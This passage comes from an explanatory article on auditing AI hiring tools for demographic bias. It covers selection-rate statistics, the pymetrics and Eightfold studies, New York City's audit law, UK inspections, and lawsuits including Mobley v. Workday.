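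The direct effect is the hardest part to interpret. It was significant in 49 of the 80 cases without photos, although those résumés never stated race or gender. The researchers conclude that the models inferred the group from other details and used it. But the models saw only the text, so the effect must have come through something in it, most likely the name. The analysis also merges rare categories to stabilize its estimates. If it merged names this way, part of what it counts as direct may be the effect of particular names.

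The division also depends on which details the researchers treat as qualifications. If a model gives a degree far more weight than the job justifies, the resulting gap still counts as an effect through qualifications. The only proxies are names and states, so an employer would have to add colleges, clubs and wording for the method to detect a penalty like the one on the student society. The employer would also need to know its applicants' race and gender.

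*PopResume* has not yet shown that it can recover a known bias, and suggests planting one as a next step. A résumé screener fine-tuned to penalize a single proxy would suit that test well.

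## Comparing selection rates across groups and jobs

A paired-résumé test uses applications that a tester has written or altered. Once a tool screens real applicants, the employer can also compare how often it advances each group. This comparison covers every proxy, including those nobody thought to test, because all of them are present in real applications. But real applicants also differ in their qualifications, which makes a gap between groups' selection rates harder to interpret.

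### The impact ratio and the z-test

If s is a group's selection rate, the impact ratio of group B is

r = s_B / s_max

where s_max is the rate of the most selected group. Suppose that this is group A, and that n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants. The two-proportion z-test divides the difference between the two rates by the amount of random variation to expect in it:

z = (s_A − s_B) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B) ]

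Here p is the selection rate of both groups combined. If the two groups had the same chance of advancing, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time.

The ratio measures how large a disparity is, and the z-test measures how easily chance could have produced it. An auditor needs both:

| Advanced from A | Advanced from B | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 | 2.83 |
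| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.83 |

The first row shows a large disparity that is unlikely to be due to chance. The second has the same ratio, but changing two decisions would have made the rates equal. In the third, the difference is as statistically significant as in the first but much smaller. The usual US definition of adverse impact therefore requires both a ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96. SHRM reported in December that the EEOC had decided to rescind its guidelines, which weakens the official standing of the 0.8 threshold but doesn't make the calculation less informative.

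The ratio also depends on how selective the tool is. Suppose scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, and B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. A cut-off that advances 65% of A advances 57% of B, for a ratio of 0.88. A stricter cut-off that advances 10% of A advances 6.9% of B, for a ratio of 0.69. A vendor that tests its tool at a lenient cut-off can therefore get a higher ratio than an employer that advances few applicants.

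### How averaging hides a disparity

Suppose an employer uses one tool for two jobs, and 100 people from each group apply for each:

| | Advanced from A | Advanced from B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 for B |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 for A |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

In each job, the ratio of the two groups' selection rates is well below four-fifths and the difference is statistically significant, but the groups' rates are equal when the jobs are combined. An applicant from group B who wants job 1 gets no benefit from group B's higher selection rate in job 2.

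Pooling jobs can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose the tool advances 70% of each group for a less competitive job and 30% of each group for a more competitive one. If 80 of group A's 100 applicants choose the less competitive job and 80 of group B's 100 choose the more competitive one, the tool advances 62% of A overall and 38% of B. The pooled ratio is 0.61, although the ratio within each job is 1.

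### The pymetrics study

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of a deployed screening system, found that pooling data across jobs had hidden disparities. It analyzed 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people submitted to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Models from one vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications. Pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no veto over the findings.

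These models scored how applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. They were not language models and did not read résumés. A model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and employers were unlikely to consider the others. For the average position, the model recommended 58.2% of applicants.

However, pymetrics took its training labels from a source that a résumé screener might also use. For each client, it used at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. Such labels can carry a group disparity even if the employer never rejected a qualified applicant. If group B makes up 5% of the staff but 20% of the database, any style of play more common in group B helps predict that a person is not an employee.

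Pymetrics tried to prevent this by adjusting each model before release to avoid disparities. In a study the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that training had constrained them in this way. When the company analyzed its own results for all positions combined, it found no disparity large enough to prompt legal scrutiny.

Bommasani and colleagues got the same answer when they pooled the data. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White ones, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant:

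| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The 10.6% is 82 of the 772 positions tested for Black applicants, not of all 1,746. Those 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black job seekers, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. The tests found 47 such positions for Asian applicants, who sent them 115,317 applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications.

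If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most recommended group, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants would have gone forward. The average gap in recommendation rates was about 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications, a gap of about 25 points.

Stanford HAI illustrates pooling with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, much like the two-job example. The table suggests that opposite gaps like these were not the main reason the pooled figures looked acceptable, since only four positions showed adverse impact on White applicants. More often, averaging probably hid large gaps in some positions because the gaps in many others were small.

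Grouping positions by occupation still hid some disparities. In computer and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.809 overall, just above the threshold, yet 8 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact. Combining men and women also hid some of the disparity. The researchers compared groups defined by both race and gender and found that 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, and 35.4% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact on Black men.

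### Multiple tests and missing data

An auditor who runs hundreds of tests will find some significant differences by chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, here to 5%. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p(k) ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

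where k is the p-value's place in the list. That result and all those before it count as significant. With five jobs and p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The first three results pass. The fourth would count as significant on its own but fails here.

The correction cut the number of positions with adverse impact from 136 to 82 for Black applicants and from 46 to 6 for Hispanic applicants, so most of the evidence of disparities for Hispanic applicants was weak. The corrected figures better describe the vendor as a whole, but the researchers note that the uncorrected ones may matter just as much in enforcement, since an agency can investigate a single employer.

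About 60% of applicants had no race on record, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could collect it. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low, because they could not count affected applicants who had not stated their race or test positions where too few applicants had stated it. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the measured gaps in selection rates could be too large or too small, because applicants who state their race may differ from those who don't.

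US law may also not cover many of the positions. Only about a third of the applicants with a known country were in the United States, and the most common city was London. Adverse impact in this study is therefore a statistical measure and should not be read as a count of legal violations.

The study does not identify what caused the disparities. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith in *Q&A* (2026) that there is no causal evidence, but guessed that behavior in the games acts as a proxy for race. Bana also suspects that the employees used as positive examples were not very diverse. It is unclear why the vendor's adjustments failed to prevent the disparities, though the applicants for a position may have differed from the people on whom the vendor had tested the model. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring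 algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (2026).

The data don't fully support the claim in Stanford HAI's summary that the tools "increase racial bias". The researchers did not know how human screeners would have treated the same applicants and had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs. The study's best-supported finding is that a vendor can adjust its models for fairness, pass a pooled audit and still have large disparities in individual jobs. That could happen just as easily with a fine-tuned résumé screener.

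### Rejection by every employer

Bommasani and colleagues also checked whether the same individuals kept failing. Pymetrics stored applicants' game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so its clients' evaluations were less separate than the clients may have believed. In 42 cases, the same model served more than one employer, so anyone who applied to those employers would get an identical score from each.

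Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average rate in the data, about 3% would have been rejected from all four. The researchers also calculated a more careful baseline from the rejection rates of the positions people actually applied to, and the observed rate was still significantly higher. Among people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, though this group had only 522 people.

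The researchers tested whether these people had merely chosen unsuitable jobs by having pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants. Results were available for 939 people, and each got a recommendation from at least 52 models. They then simulated applications to a wider but still realistic range of positions. People would have needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

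Some correlation between employers' decisions is reasonable, because a strong candidate for one job is often a strong candidate for another. The researchers could not separate this from the effect of sharing a vendor. They compared their results with data from Kline and colleagues' experiment, where rejections by different companies looked independent. But Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, which removes an important reason for employers to agree. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the shared vendor caused the excess rejections.

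A vendor that fine-tunes one résumé screener on many clients' records could produce the same pattern, and no client would see it in its own data. Only someone with access to the vendor's records can check whether the same people are rejected everywhere they apply.

### Eightfold's comparison

The test mentioned earlier is the closest published comparison for a model trained on hiring outcomes. Anzenberg and colleagues, who all work for Eightfold, compared the company's Match Score with nine general models that had no fine-tuning. They sampled about 10,000 candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024 data that Eightfold had assembled for a bias audit. A label on each pair showed whether the candidate had succeeded, for example by reaching an on-site interview or getting an offer. Match Score had trained only on earlier records.

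The researchers turned each model's scores into decisions by using its median score as the cut-off, then calculated the lowest impact ratio for any group. These are six of the ten results:

| Model | Accuracy (AUC) | Lowest ratio by gender | Lowest ratio by race | Lowest ratio by race and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
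| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.938 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 0.74 | 0.907 | 0.667 | 0.666 |
| Deepseek R1 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

AUC is the chance that a model scores a random successful candidate above a random unsuccessful one. Match Score was the most accurate by this measure and had by far the smallest racial disparities. GPT-4o was more even by gender, selecting women and men at almost equal rates, while Match Score selected 64.2% of women and 59.9% of men.

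The difference in racial selection-rate ratios between Match Score and most of the general models is too large to be chance. The 95% confidence interval for Match Score's lowest ratio runs from about 0.90 to 1.02, and GPT-4o's from 0.70 to 0.85. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell below the four-fifths mark and Deepseek R1 just above it, but all three intervals include 0.8, so the true ratios for these models could be on either side.

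Reporting only the lowest ratio also exaggerates disparities when there are many small groups. If 14 groups of 200 people each had a true selection rate of 60%, the highest and lowest observed rates would typically differ by about 12 percentage points by chance alone, giving a ratio of around 0.82. The comparison by race and gender combined used 14 groups. The exaggeration affects Match Score as well as its competitors, so it can't explain why Match Score did better, but it makes the general models' disparities look larger than they are.

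The more serious problem is that the comparison pooled candidates from many industries and roles. The pymetrics study shows that pooling can hide larger disparities in particular jobs, and this could be true of Match Score's 0.957. Pooling could also have lowered the general models' ratios if some groups applied more often for jobs in which those models gave everyone low scores. A table of results by job would have helped settle both questions.

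Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the general models' disparities to "inherent bias within the LLMs". The data do not establish that, because candidates chose which jobs to apply for, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot account for those choices. The design of the accuracy test also favored Match Score, because it scored models on agreement with the kind of hiring outcomes that only Match Score had been trained on.

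According to Eightfold's *Evaluating AI fairness and accuracy in hiring models*, the company continuously audits the model for fairness. The comparison is good evidence that a model trained on hiring outcomes can have small pooled disparities, at least when its developer works to reduce them. It is not evidence that such training is harmless by itself, or that training on another employer's records would give the same result.

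### What a disparity cannot show by itself

A low impact ratio can come from a difference in qualifications. Suppose a tool advances 80% of applicants who hold a certain license and 20% of those who don't, regardless of group. If 60% of group A and 30% of group B hold the license, the tool advances 56% of A and 38% of B, a ratio of 0.68. Whether this is a defect depends on whether the job requires the license. The employer can check whether qualifications explain the low ratio by running the regression used to audit the labels, this time with the tool's decision as the outcome.

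A ratio of 1 can be just as misleading. Suppose 100 people from each group apply, of whom 40 from A and 60 from B are well qualified. If the tool advances 40 well-qualified people from each group, the selection rates are equal, but it has advanced all of the well-qualified applicants from A and only two-thirds of those from B.

The ratio also depends on who applies. Say the tool advances 50 of 100 applicants from each group, and the employer then advertises more widely among group B. This brings in 60 more applicants with less experience on average, and 10 of them advance. The selection rate for B falls from 50% to 37.5%, and the ratio falls from 1 to 0.75, even though more people from B advance and the tool treats nobody worse than before. An employer that watched only the ratio might conclude that it should stop advertising to group B.

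Small samples limit what an employer can learn about a single job. An employer needs about 98 applicants per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between selection rates of 60% and 40%. With 15 per group, a tool that advances 9 people from group A and 6 from group B gives a ratio of 0.67, but the z of 1.1 is too low to be statistically significant. A job can also meet a minimum of 30 applicants with known race and still have very few from one group. Finding no significant disparity in such a job doesn't mean that the tool is fair.

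### Monitoring after release

The employer should first make sure it can reconstruct each decision. For every application, it needs to record the job, the date, the model version, the score, the cut-off and the result, including when the tool failed to give a score. For a language model, the version record should include the prompt and any update by an outside provider, since either can change the scores. The employer should keep applicants' self-reported race and gender in a separate file that the tool cannot read, and report how many people left those questions blank.

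The audit can then make one table for each job and model version, showing each group's number of applicants, selection rate, impact ratio and z-score. Groups defined by both race and gender should have their own rows where there are enough applicants.

Pooling results from different versions of the model can hide a disparity, just as pooling jobs can. Suppose the old version advanced half of the 300 applicants from each group, while the new one has so far advanced 50 of 100 from A and 35 of 100 from B. The ratio for both versions combined is 0.93, which would raise little concern, but for the new version alone it is 0.70, with a z of 2.1. The employer could catch this earlier by running the new version on recent applications before switching to it. Since both versions would score the same people, a change in the ratio could not come from a change in who applied.

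For jobs with few applicants, the employer can combine the test results instead of pooling the applicants. Suppose there are 20 jobs, each with 10 applicants from each group, and for each job the tool advances 6 from A and 4 from B. Each job has a z of only 0.89, but adding the 20 z-scores and dividing by the square root of 20 gives a combined z of 4.0, which is strong evidence of a consistent disparity. This method compares people only with others who applied for the same job, so it avoids the false disparity that pooling can create. Gaps in opposite directions still cancel out, as they would in the two-job example, so the employer also needs the separate results.

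How often an employer tests a tool also affects the number of false alarms. An employer that tests a fair tool on each month's new applicants, at the usual 5% significance level, has a 46% chance of at least one significant result within a year. It can reduce false alarms by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across jobs and months, then checking whether a disparity appears again in new data. A very large gap may justify pausing the tool before that second check.

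The employer should measure the recruiters' decisions separately from the tool's. If the tool and the recruiters each have an impact ratio of 0.85 against the same group, both ratios are above the four-fifths mark, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.72. Separate figures show which stage contributes more to the disparity, though some of the recruiters' share may come from the tool if they rely on its scores.

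An employer cannot tell from selection rates whether the rejected applicants would have done well. In the interview with Smith, Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage, see how they fare, and repeat this regularly as the work changes. The average position in the pymetrics data had 2,404 applications, of which the model would reject about 1,000. Letting through 5% of those rejected would add about 50 people, enough to estimate roughly how many suitable applicants the tool misses but too few to compare groups reliably. For that, an employer would have to combine results from several similar jobs. The random sample would also help break the feedback loop described earlier.

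Employers that buy a screening tool need the vendor's help with much of this. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring adverse impact for each position, and warn that official guidance for New York City's audit law appears to call for auditors to merge data across positions and employers. Bommasani adds in the interview that vendors should test every model separately and that employers should ask for those results before buying.

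When a disparity persists, the employer can use the earlier tests to look for its cause. It can compare applicants with similar qualifications, run paired résumés through the exact version of the tool in use, and swap the details that attribution links to low scores. If the disparity began with a new version, the employer should first check the new training labels, the prompt and the cut-off. If the tool hadn't changed, the employer should first look at how the applicants or the job changed.

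## How lawsuits and regulators bring defects to light

A rejected applicant sees a single decision and usually can't tell whether software was involved. Detecting a demographic penalty requires the results of many applicants, which employers and vendors hold. A vendor can also choose which of its own audit results to publish. Pymetrics found no serious disparity in its pooled data, and the disparities in individual jobs were discovered only because it gave its records to outside researchers.

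Few vendors voluntarily give outsiders the evidence needed to find defects, so outsiders mostly depend on the law to get it. Some laws make employers publish audits, and some regulators can inspect a company's systems. In the pretrial stage of a US lawsuit called discovery, a judge can order each side to hand over relevant evidence.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, calls it the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that an employer using a covered tool must get an independent bias audit of it every year, post the results and tell candidates about the tool.

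The auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool produces scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though the figure might help someone sue.

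Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance*, students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that replace human judgment or substantially assist it, and each employer decides whether its tool qualifies. Outsiders therefore can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one that has no covered tool.

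New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and identified 17 possible violations, while the department had found one. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but they do little to deter employers if the department rarely finds violations.

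Even with full compliance, the median rule can make a selective tool look more even than it is. In the earlier example, where group B's average score is a fifth of a standard deviation lower, a cut-off that advances 10% of group A gives a ratio of 0.69. An audit at the median would report about 0.85 if the groups were the same size.

Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they may combine the records of several employers, which can hide a disparity in a particular job. They don't have to examine age or disability. They don't have to look at the training labels either, so nobody could tell from a bad ratio whether the model had learned from biased decisions.

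### What UK inspectors found

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, audited companies that develop or supply recruitment tools, with the companies' consent, and published its findings in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others inferred gender or ethnicity, for instance from a candidate's name, and the ICO judged these inferences too unreliable for monitoring bias. Some collected far more personal information than necessary. The ICO made nearly 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them fully or partly.

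An outsider who saw only selection rates would have missed these practices. Guessing people's groups also distorts the rates. Suppose a tool advances 60% of group A and 40% of group B, the groups are equally large, and the vendor guesses each person's group correctly 80% of the time. The vendor would measure rates of 56% and 44%, giving a ratio of 0.79 instead of the true 0.67.

The ICO described how the companies handled data but did not publish the size of any disparity in a tool's results. Its audits therefore provide little evidence of whether the models had learned discrimination from past decisions.

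### *Mobley v. Workday*

The lawsuit that has gone furthest into these questions concerns Workday, whose software employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he submitted more than 100 applications through Workday's platform and was rejected every time, sometimes within an hour or outside business hours.

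In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* quotes her reasoning that the number and timing of the rejections, together with the allegation that Workday's systems "rely on biased training data", made it plausible that something other than qualifications had caused the rejections. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the decision was not a finding that the training data were biased.

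The complaint against Workday describes two ways its algorithms might discriminate. It alleges that they train only on a company's current employees, so they favor people who resemble the existing workforce. It also alleges that one feature, the Workday Assessment Connector, detects when an employer disfavors members of a protected group and then recommends fewer of them. Workday responded that the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI, but offered no evidence for this at the time. Both allegations and Workday's response appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025).

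Workday denies discriminating. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare applicants' qualifications with those the employer wants, and that they "are not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". Even if that is true, the tools could penalize a group through proxies. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have signaled race (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Karvonen and Marks found that general-purpose models treated Morehouse as a signal of race, but they did not test Workday's software.

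#### Who can join, and what they must prove

In May 2025, Lin allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim if Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened their applications since September 2020 and had not recommended them. This preliminary certification required little evidence. It mainly meant that applicants would receive notice of the case and could opt in.

To win on disparate impact, the plaintiffs must show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity. They don't have to prove how a model acquired its bias. A verdict against Workday might therefore not establish whether its tools learned bias from past decisions or had some other defect.

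Lin also distinguished between Workday's recommendations and an employer's own rules. If an employer chose the criteria and the software merely applied them, Workday would be no more liable than the maker of a spreadsheet. A model trained on an employer's decisions would be harder to classify, since it applies the employer's preferences but nobody wrote them down as rules. Lin deferred the question of how much of any disparity comes from employers' preferences and how much from Workday's algorithms.

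Workday objected that its features might affect applicants differently at different employers. Lin answered that such variation does not defeat the case if statistics can prove the overall effect. That helps the plaintiffs proceed as a group, but opposite age gaps at different employers could cancel out when the data are pooled.

#### The 2026 rulings

On March 6, 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Bussing notes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that courts had allowed such claims for years. Lin dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim because the complaint did not explain how screening software could have detected cancer or asthma.

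The plaintiff rewrote the claim to allege that the tools can pick up on signs of ill health, such as medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Lin let the claim go ahead on June 22, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Lin also held that California's discrimination law can apply to what Workday does at its California headquarters, even when the applicant and the job are elsewhere. But the judge dismissed a new claim of bias against Asian Americans, and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for using the same tools in its own hiring, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add either.

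#### What discovery has and hasn't produced

Early in discovery in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, the plaintiffs asked for the group membership of people in the data that Workday had used to check its models for bias. Workday replied that no such data exist, and Laurel Beeler, the magistrate judge who handles discovery disputes in the case, accepted this in a 2025 discovery order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Without some record or estimate of group membership, nobody could have calculated selection rates by group from the data Workday used. Workday could still have tested for bias in ways that don't require applicants' real group membership, such as by using paired résumés.

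The plaintiffs also wanted the results of Workday's bias tests. On May 29, 2026, Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protects them, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Beeler also held that Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet. In June the company said that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*), but outsiders can't check that statement against the test results.

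In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays privileged. This is sensible advice for a defendant, and it may encourage some companies to test when they otherwise wouldn't. It also lets a company find a demographic penalty in its own tool and keep the finding from the people affected.

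Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because its contracts leave the customers in control of those data. The plaintiffs can subpoena the employers, but some employers had already told them to ask Workday. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises employers to negotiate clear rights to their applicants' scores and the vendor's bias tests before signing a contract.

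Because Workday uses its own tools to hire, it had to produce the workforce reports it files with the federal government. These reports count employees by race, sex and type of job. They don't record who applied or how the software scored each applicant, so they are at best indirect evidence about the tools.

#### Where the case stands

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes both filings. Lin will hear the motions on March 9, 2027.

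Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined the case. The disputed features come from two companies that trained them on different data, and each customer chooses whether to turn them on. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data from discovery did not include it, and offered no opinion on causation. If that is accurate, it seriously weakens the age claim, which requires evidence of both a disparity and its cause.

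In their statements, the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any inference from the rejections alone, since most applicants for most jobs are rejected, but it doesn't show that the features had no effect. Nearly everyone who joins a lawsuit over rejections has been rejected, so whether the features changed a group's rejection rate can't be determined from their accounts.

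### The Sirius XM and Eightfold cases

Arshon Harper sued the broadcaster Sirius XM in a federal court in Michigan in August 2025, alleging intentional and unintentional race discrimination. Harper, who is Black, applied for about 150 jobs there, and all but one of his applications failed to advance, according to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Bias* (2025). One of the lawyers in the case also represents Mobley.

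Of the three lawsuits, Harper's makes the most direct claim about past decisions. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the complaint alleges that the company's AI relied on historical hiring data and so perpetuated earlier bias. It also alleges that the screening software, from the vendor iCIMS, scores applicants on possible proxies such as their schools, home zip codes and employment histories, according to Metz Lewis' *The Monday Coffee Brief*. Applicants can't normally see a vendor's training data, so the claim about historical data is probably an inference that would have to be tested in discovery.

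Sirius XM has asked for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling based on the written claims and answers, without a trial. It filed its final arguments for that motion on March 12, 2026, according to the docket on PacerMonitor. Such a ruling would decide whether the claims are legally sufficient, but would not establish how the software was trained.

In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, the vendor whose Match Score trains on hiring outcomes, in a California state court. *Kistler v. Eightfold* concerns consumer reporting rather than discrimination. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold secretly scores applicants' "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5, and that these scores count as consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law that governs credit reports (National Law Review, *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, 2026). Eightfold disputes the claims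 (Fortune, 2026). By April the case had a federal case number (Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026).

If the plaintiffs win, applicants could gain rights to see their reports and correct errors in them. One person's score can't reveal a disparity between groups, but researchers could collect scores from thousands of applicants and compare groups without the vendor's cooperation. Applicants who volunteer their scores might not be typical, however.

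No court in these three cases has found that a model learned bias from past decisions, and the best-known earlier settlement over hiring software didn't involve such a finding either. In that settlement, the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to resolve an EEOC suit alleging that it had programmed its software to reject older applicants automatically, according to Epstein Becker Green. The alleged cut-offs were 55 for women and 60 for men. A fixed rule is much easier to prove than a learned penalty because it is written in the code and rejects everyone on one side of the cut-off.

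### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The EEOC supported Mobley's case with a brief in 2024, but federal policy has since changed. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability (Executive Order 14281). The government also removed its guidance on AI in hiring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The Office of Legal Counsel's memo of June 2026 and the EEOC's December vote to rescind the 1978 guidelines moved federal policy further in the same direction.

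Critics of liability for unequal results argue that it pushes employers to manage those results by race, which is itself discrimination. An employer that fears a lawsuit may adjust scores until the impact ratios look acceptable, even if the original differences reflected qualifications. The concern has some basis, since a tool can reach an impact ratio of 1 by passing over well-qualified people from one group.

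Opponents reply that the law already lets an employer defend a practice by showing that the job requires it, so unequal results alone don't decide a case. They also point out that intent is a poor test for software. A model that lowers scores for members of a student society has no motive, and the people who trained it may not know about the penalty. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the rest of Mobley's case depends on it because his intentional discrimination claims failed in 2024.

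Opponents have the stronger argument about learned bias, because without disparate-impact liability an employer could escape responsibility for it simply by not looking for it. The supporters' objection is more persuasive against using the four-fifths rule as a target than against investigating a large disparity.

Private plaintiffs can still sue. According to Mondaq, courts remain bound by precedent, and state agencies don't have to pull back because the federal government has. But the EEOC can demand an employer's records during an investigation, before anyone sues. Private plaintiffs must first persuade a judge that their claims are plausible, and Mobley's lawyers were still fighting over applicant data three years after the case began.

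The practical loss may be smaller than it sounds, because the agency had done little in this area. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) states that even before the executive order, the EEOC had never brought its own suit over an employer's use of AI. Others describe the iTutorGroup case as the EEOC's first such suit. The disagreement seems to depend on whether a programmed age limit counts as AI.

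### Testing and record-keeping rules elsewhere

California's rules on automated hiring decisions, which took effect in October 2025, require employers to keep applications, selection criteria and data from automated tools for four years. The rules don't require a bias test, but a court can consider whether the employer ran one, how recent and thorough it was, and what the employer did about the results. This gives employers some reason to disclose tests they might otherwise keep privileged. An employer that relies on a test in its defense would probably have to show it to the other side.

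Poor records can also hurt an employer. CDF Labor Law warns that a plaintiff or agency may be able to infer adverse impact if a company fails to keep data on it. Connecticut employers have been unable to use AI as a defense against a discrimination claim since October 1, 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). This rule settles who is responsible, but it doesn't by itself give applicants any data.

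Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. The original version required employers to assess high-risk AI systems for algorithmic discrimination every year and keep records of the assessments. Lawmakers postponed the law in 2025, before any of those duties took effect.

The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk and requires developers to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. That examination would cover the labels that New York's auditors can ignore. The software must also log its operation automatically, and employers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. Six months of logs would help an inspector who arrives soon after a problem appears, but would be of little use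 in a case like Mobley's, which covers applications going back to 2020.
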